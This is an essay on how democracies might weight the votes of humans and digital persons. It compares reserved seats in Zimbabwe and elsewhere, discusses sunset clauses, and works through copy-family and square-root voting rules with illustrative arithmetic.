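Turkish Cypriots and white Zimbabweans both had extra seats, but for different reasons. Turkish Cypriots feared that the majority would join the island to another country, while white Zimbabweans had ruled the majority until shortly before. Rhodesia's 1969 constitution gave whites 50 of the 66 seats in the lower house, and a 1978 settlement still gave them 28 out of 100. The British-brokered agreement of 1979 reduced this to 20. The party of Ian Smith, who had led the white government, won all 20 in 1980 and 15 in 1985.

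Those seats could be defended because they helped to end a war, reassured people whose skills and capital the new state needed, and left the Black majority with 80 seats and control of the government. But a few thousand white farmers still owned much of the best land, and the extra seats gave more political weight to people who already had far more economic power than most. According to *Abizadeh on Majoritarianism*, Abizadeh's argument concerns minorities likely to be economically weaker than the majority. White Zimbabweans were plainly not economically weaker, so they belong with Levitsky and Ziblatt's powerful minorities.

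When digital persons first got the vote, humans' position would be much closer to that of white Zimbabweans than to that of Turkish Cypriots. They would own nearly everything, run the courts and the police, and have written the rules. They might have bought, sold and deleted digital persons only a few years earlier. Extra seats would then help a dominant group keep its position after losing its majority. If that were their purpose, Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with racial privilege would be fair.

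Humans would differ from Zimbabwe's white minority in important ways. Unlike people of different races, humans and digital persons need different things to live, so a majority that miscalculated the price of food could kill humans without affecting anyone else. White Zimbabweans who disliked the new government could leave, as many did in the 1980s, whereas humans would have no other planet to go to. Humans could also lose their advantages quickly. If digital persons worked faster and for less money, wealth would move to them, and within a few decades humans might be poor, slow and few.

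Humans might begin as former rulers and end as a vulnerable minority. Their case for special protection would grow stronger as they lost the power to write it into a constitution. This makes it hard to judge the motives of anyone who proposes extra seats for humans early on. It also counts against reserving the seats for humans as such, since a rule could instead protect whichever group was outnumbered and poorer.

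In the first years, digital persons might be 1% of voters, and nothing would stop humans from outvoting them on deletion, wages or the price of electricity. A rule that gave outnumbered groups a fifth of the seats would therefore benefit digital persons first. Humans who rejected the rule then, but asked for it once they were outnumbered, would have no good answer to the charge that they were seeking privilege.

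South Africa found another way to reassure a white minority that was giving up power. Its interim constitution let any party with at least 5% of the seats in the National Assembly claim places in the cabinet until the 1999 election. The rule did not mention race, and the constitution reserved no seats for white people. The National Party, which had introduced apartheid, joined the government on these terms in 1994 and left in 1996. The same rule could give a human party cabinet places while it stayed above the threshold, but a human party with 1% of the vote would get none.

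### Sunset clauses

Mráz (2023) offers a principle for choosing the end date in a sunset clause. He accepts that permanent minorities are sometimes owed more than equal power, but he considers unequal power a drawback even when equality of status requires it. Affirmative action in politics should therefore last only until social reform makes equal status compatible with equal power. Under this principle, extra seats for humans would be permanent only if no reform could ever make humans secure as equal voters.

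Zimbabwe's clause set no expiry date for the white seats. For seven years, only a unanimous vote of the House of Assembly could remove them, which gave every white member a veto. After that, 70 of the 100 votes were enough, and the House abolished the seats in 1987, as soon as the period ended. White Zimbabweans continued to vote and hold office as ordinary citizens. Large-scale seizures of white farms began in 2000, but keeping the seats would not have prevented them, because 20 members out of 100 could not have stopped a determined government.

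Lebanon and Bosnia set no date for ending their group quotas. In Lebanon, the Taif agreement made ending religious quotas a national goal but left the timing to a parliament whose members owed their seats to those quotas. The Dayton agreement, written to stop a war, gave each of Bosnia's three peoples the means to block a change. Both systems are still in place more than thirty years later.

India's 1950 constitution reserved seats for the lowest castes and tribal peoples, roughly in proportion to their numbers, for ten years. Parliament has extended the reservation every decade since, most recently to 2030. The extensions do not necessarily mean the time limit failed, because discrimination against these groups has continued and each renewal has required a new vote. In 2020, parliament let a smaller privilege lapse, the president's power to fill two seats with Anglo-Indians.

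The hardest question about extra human seats would be who decides whether to extend them. A digital majority with that power could refuse just when humans needed the protection most. If humans alone decided, the seats would be permanent in practice, since humans would have no reason to give them up. A body with equal numbers from both groups would deadlock, so the outcome would depend on the rule for ties. One solution would be to fix the test in advance, for example by ending the extra seats once most humans had been on the winning side in at least 40% of contested votes for ten years. Humans might be tempted to lose votes on purpose to keep the seats, but they would have to sacrifice a great many decisions to do it.

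## Majorities made by copying

Someone might create digital persons in order to outvote humans, whereas nobody created the people of California or Germany to outvote their neighbours. Humans could therefore give a reason for unequal weights that no small state ever had. A majority that a company could produce in a data centre seems to have a weaker claim to rule than one that grew over generations.

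### Votes for sale

The argument starts from the premise that political power should not be for sale. If every copy of a digital person had a full vote, anyone could buy votes by paying for copies. A group's voting weight should therefore not rise in proportion to the number of copies in it.

Some organisations openly sell votes. The book Plurality lists "one-share-one-vote" in companies among the settings where treating voters equally is obviously inappropriate. If voters could be copied cheaply and each copy had an equal vote, a general election would start to resemble a shareholders' meeting, because people could buy votes by paying for copies.

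Copying differs from bribery because nobody involved has to be dishonest. A secret ballot discourages bribery because the buyer cannot check how the voter voted, but it would not discourage copying, since a copy would sincerely vote as her original did. A closer parallel is the old English practice in which landowners divided land among their dependants so that each would meet the property qualification for a county vote. Parliament declared such transfers void in 1696. But those dependants owned the land only on paper, whereas a copy would be a real person with interests of her own, so cancelling her vote would be much harder to justify.

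The argument also holds only if the buyer can predict how the copies will vote. If they soon began voting differently, copying would be a poor investment. But copies may be easy to influence even if nobody built them to obey. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy.

### The duplication test

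Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept the same rules for humans who could reproduce as fast as digital minds can. They imagine people making a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably limit how fast anyone could reproduce, because otherwise a few enthusiasts could bankrupt any welfare system. Prospective parents might have to post a bond covering the child's needs, or obtain a permit under a quota.

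Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would change so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". They suggest that the creator might have to share her own voting power with her copies. If she made nine, she and each copy would have a tenth of a vote.

Most people could probably accept that rule, because the person who chose to make the copies would bear part of the burden and the copies would remember making the choice. The test is less helpful when the creator and the original are different people. If a firm made a million copies of one employee, its owner would have only one vote to share among them. Taking the votes from the employee instead would penalise her for something she might not have chosen. The test also depends on what human societies would accept, and the voters who first wrote such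 a rule would all be originals.

### Earlier ideas about copied voters

Much of the earlier thinking about copied voters concerns "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) uses economics and other sciences to predict how a society of ems would work. He thinks giving each em one vote would work badly. Weighting votes by how fast each em runs seems feasible to him, although it would require intrusive monitoring.

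Readers of the web forum Less Wrong discussed a similar idea in *Ideas wanted*, a post in which the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford asked how democracy might survive among ems. One asked whether an em that ran at ten times human speed should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year term of government would feel like forty years. Another replied that if ems could buy speed, this would roughly mean more power for the rich. That reply seems decisive for anyone who objects to selling political power, because a buyer could gain votes by paying for speed instead of copies. Hanson is predicting what competition would produce, so he does not rely on that objection, and he includes vote sales among the practices ems may adopt.

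Another contributor to the discussion proposed dividing a person's voting power between her and her copies when she is copied. The total would stay constant, so the political balance would shift only when somebody changed her mind.

Short-lived copies would complicate this proposal. Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies that do one task and are then deleted. If copying split the original's vote in half and deletion destroyed the copy's half, a worker who made one temporary copy a day would have less than a thousandth of a vote after ten days (own arithmetic). To prevent this, a deleted copy's share would have to go back to the survivors, which would give copies who disagreed about politics a reason to want each other deleted.

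### Copy-families as units

A copy-family is all the digital persons copied from one original mind. Hanson calls this a clan, and expects clans to act as units in politics and finance because their members would trust each other more than identical twins do. A constitution could treat copy-families much as the European Parliament treats member states, giving larger families more votes but fewer votes per member. An uncopied human would count as a family of one.

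Under a square-root version of this rule, a family of n members would have √n votes. An uncopied human would have one vote. A family of 10,000 would have 100 votes, or a hundredth of a vote for each member. This is one compromise between giving every member a vote and giving the whole family a single vote. Penrose derived the square root for people who vote independently, which copies might not do, so his derivation does not show that it is the right rule for them.

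Suppose there are 8 billion uncopied humans and 8 trillion digital persons. These numbers are only an illustration, since *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as largely hypothetical for now. If the digital persons descend from 1,000 originals, the number of clans that Hanson expects to earn most wages, each family has 8 billion members and 89,443 votes. The thousand families together have about 89 million votes, while humans have 8 billion, or 98.9% of the total. If every digital person is instead a distinct original with a full vote, humans hold 0.1%.

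The table gives the human percentage of all votes under three rules (own arithmetic).

| Digital originals | Members per family | One vote per person | Square root of family size | One vote per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 billion | 0.1 | 98.9 | over 99.99 |
| 8 million | 1 million | 0.1 | 50 | 99.9 |
| 8 trillion | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every row has the same number of digital persons, so the small number of originals is what protects humans under the two family rules. The human share also depends heavily on the exponent. With Pukelsheim and Grimmett's exponent of 0.8095 instead of the square root, humans would hold only about 7% of the votes in the first row (own arithmetic).

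Treating families as units also helps with counting. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) point out in *Artificial Persons* that "one person, one vote" presupposes that persons are discrete and easy to count. They doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can duplicate itself at will and merge the duplicates again. Giving each family one vote avoids the question. The square-root rule still needs a count, but errors matter less because doubling the count raises a family's votes by only 41%.

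Copies that shared a single vote would not matter less in other ways, and a state would still have to take each one's pain fully into account. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, separates the question of whether duplicate brains are one person or two from that of how much experience they have. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one.

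### What a bought vote would cost

Suppose developing a new original costs $1 million and making a copy costs $100. With one vote per person, a buyer who already had an original could get votes for $100 each. Under the square-root rule, she would need a million copies of one original to get a thousand votes. This resembles quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on a question costs n² credits, so each further vote costs more than the last.

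But the buyer could also start new families. Her cheapest strategy would be to spend as much on copying each original as on developing it, which means making 10,000 copies of each. Each family would cost $2 million and have 100 votes, or $20,000 a vote. In general, if an original costs C and a copy costs c, the lowest price per vote is 2√(Cc), as long as C is at least c (own derivation).

The square-root rule would make votes 200 times as expensive in this example, but the price per vote would stop rising once the buyer began to add families. A million votes would cost $20 billion, which some companies could afford. Giving each family only one vote would raise the price to about $1 million per vote.

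These prices depend on new originals being expensive. If a one-dollar edit could turn a copy into a new original, every copy could count as her own family, and a vote would cost $101. The law would have to define families by descent, so that an edited copy stayed in the family she came from. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copy history, which would help establish descent.

Buyers could get round a rule of descent too. A developer might train a new mind from scratch on the same data as an old one. The new mind would have no ancestor, even if it voted identically to the old one. Minds that merged could belong to several families. More seriously, Bostrom and Shulman worry about any mass-produced minds that reliably support a cause, whether or not they are copies. Eight trillion separately designed loyalists would each have a full vote under every rule in the table. A rule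 that discounts copies would therefore also need a ban on building political loyalties into voters.

### Copies who grow apart

Copies of the same person will always have a common origin, but they may become less alike over time. Two copies of a young engineer might have different careers, friends and politics forty years later, and by then there would be little reason to make them share a vote.

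One suggestion in *Ideas wanted* is to give copies their own votes after a waiting period, as we do with children. This would stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards, but another contributor objected that designers could make minds that never diverged. An alternative is to test whether copies have diverged, though the same discussion includes the objection that people could easily cheat. Officials would also have to examine citizens' minds or ask how they voted. Discussing tests for personhood, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that examining a prospective citizen's psychology in detail would be profoundly disrespectful.

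A long waiting period seems fairer than a test because it treats all copies alike. It would have to run on calendar time, since a mind a thousand times faster than a human would live through eighteen years in less than a week (own arithmetic). It would also make buying votes more expensive, because the buyer would have to keep each copy running throughout the wait. But once all 8 trillion copies had waited long enough, humans would again hold 0.1% of the votes.

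### Twins and fractions of a vote

Digital persons could fairly ask why humans face no similar discount. Identical twins each have a vote, and a couple with ten children may raise ten voters who agree with them. One contributor to *Ideas wanted* says that children's politics already correlate highly with their parents' and that families tend to act together.

The best reason to discount the votes of copies but not those of identical twins is that nobody can produce human voters quickly, cheaply and with predictable opinions. Twins are born without political views, and their parents pay to raise them for eighteen years before either can vote. Resemblance alone is not a good enough reason to discount votes, but the argument would also apply to twins if someone could make them by the million as fully formed adults.

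That answer may not satisfy someone whose vote has almost disappeared. With 1,000 originals, the square-root rule gives each digital person one 89,443rd of a human's vote. This disparity is about 1,300 times the one between Wyoming and California (own arithmetic). Emma, the emulated adult in Bradley and Saad's example, would have practically no say because she has 8 billion relatives she may never have wanted.

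Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances may have collective rights as well as shared responsibilities. This would reassure Emma somewhat if her family thought and acted as one, but if its members had become strangers, a share in the family's votes would be a poor substitute for a vote of her own. Even a united family of 8 billion, as large as humanity, would hold only about 0.001% of all votes (own arithmetic).

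Someone could also dilute Emma's vote on purpose. If a political opponent stole a copy of her and ran it 99 times, she would have a tenth of a vote instead of a whole one. The law could exclude unauthorised copies from the count, but that would deny a vote to 99 people who were victims of the same theft.

A minimum vote for each person would help Emma but reduce humans' share of the vote. If nobody could have less than a hundredth of a vote, the 8 trillion digital persons would have at least 80 billion votes, and humans would hold at most 9% of the total. No formula avoids this conflict, because humans outnumbered a thousand to one need votes that count a thousand times as much as a digital person's to hold half the total.

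### Whether the rule discriminates

Shulman and Bostrom take the principle of substrate non-discrimination from earlier work by Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It holds that two beings who differ only in what they run on have equal moral status. A fixed bonus for humans is hard to reconcile with this principle, because even an emulation with no copies would have less voting weight than a human.

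The copy-family rule satisfies it. An uncopied digital person would have a full vote. A human who made 9,999 digital copies of herself would have a hundredth of a vote, the same as each copy, even though she still had a body. If every human had a thousand digital copies, all families would be the same size, and humans would hold 0.1% of the votes, the same share as if every person had one vote (own arithmetic).

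The companion principle, ontogeny non-discrimination, applies the same idea to beings who differ only in how they came into existence. The rule comes closer to violating this one, since a copied person may have a smaller vote than an otherwise identical person whom nobody copied. But the discount depends on how many relatives a person has, not on how she was made. The original loses as much as her copies do, and if the law counts only living relatives, a copy who outlives them all gets a full vote. Both principles also concern moral status, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that practical reasons can justify the law treating equals unequally.

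Even a neutral rule would have a one-sided effect here, because almost all large families would be digital. Humans might therefore support the rule only because it favoured them, and then call it a safeguard against bought votes. A good test of their motives would be whether they kept the rule when it stopped helping them. If there were 8 trillion distinct digital originals, for example, they would have to accept 0.1% of the votes.

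### Limiting the creation of voters

A society could instead keep votes equal and limit how many voters anyone may create. No living person would have a reduced vote, and people who were never created could not complain. If the law limited growth to 2% a year, an existing population of 80 million digital persons would take about 233 years to reach 8 billion, compared with less than seven months if it doubled every month (own arithmetic).

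Bostrom and Shulman argue that societies must regulate AI reproduction anyway, to keep a basic income affordable and to prevent firms from creating minds whose lives would go badly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimal standards for the kinds of mind that people may create. One such standard could require employers to use, wherever possible, systems that are not persons, so that limits on new voters need not limit the supply of digital labour.

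Hanson thinks regulating copying would take strong global coordination and surveillance, which would be hard to manage. A contributor to *Ideas wanted* predicts that licensing would produce either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underworld that the government brutally represses. Bostrom and Shulman offer a partial remedy for the loss of privacy under surveillance, a digital inspector that would search a computer, report any crimes and then forget everything else.

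A rule based on copy-families would need less surveillance than a limit on creation, because officials would mainly have to check the ancestry of people who came forward to vote, rather than find copies that their owners were hiding. Hidden copies could keep their relatives' votes from shrinking, but they could not vote themselves.

In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers giving AI systems that might be persons a fraction of a vote, such as 15% of a vote for a system with a 15% chance of being a person. He objects that large numbers of such systems could still sway elections, while any that really were persons would be seriously oppressed. He thinks it might be better to grant some rights in full and withhold others. Voting and reproduction would be easier to withhold than free speech or protection from assault, because systems that could reproduce easily and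 had full voting rights could have huge and unpredictable political effects.

Because the danger he describes comes from combining copying with equal votes, limiting reproduction could make it safe to leave votes equal. That seems to burden existing digital persons less than reducing their votes would, since they would keep an equal say in what the limits should be. But the limits would have to be in place before digital persons became a majority, because they could then vote to lift them.

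The manufactured-majority argument supports discounting copies, so it favours humans only as long as digital persons belong to a few large families of copies. Humans would lose that advantage if most digital persons were distinct originals, or if humans copied themselves just as often. The argument also would not justify discounting copies who had lived apart long enough to form their own opinions, or discounting anyone if an independent authority kept people from creating voters for political gain. If digital persons became a majority under those conditions, nobody would have manufactured that majority, and humans who still wanted extra seats would need a different argument.
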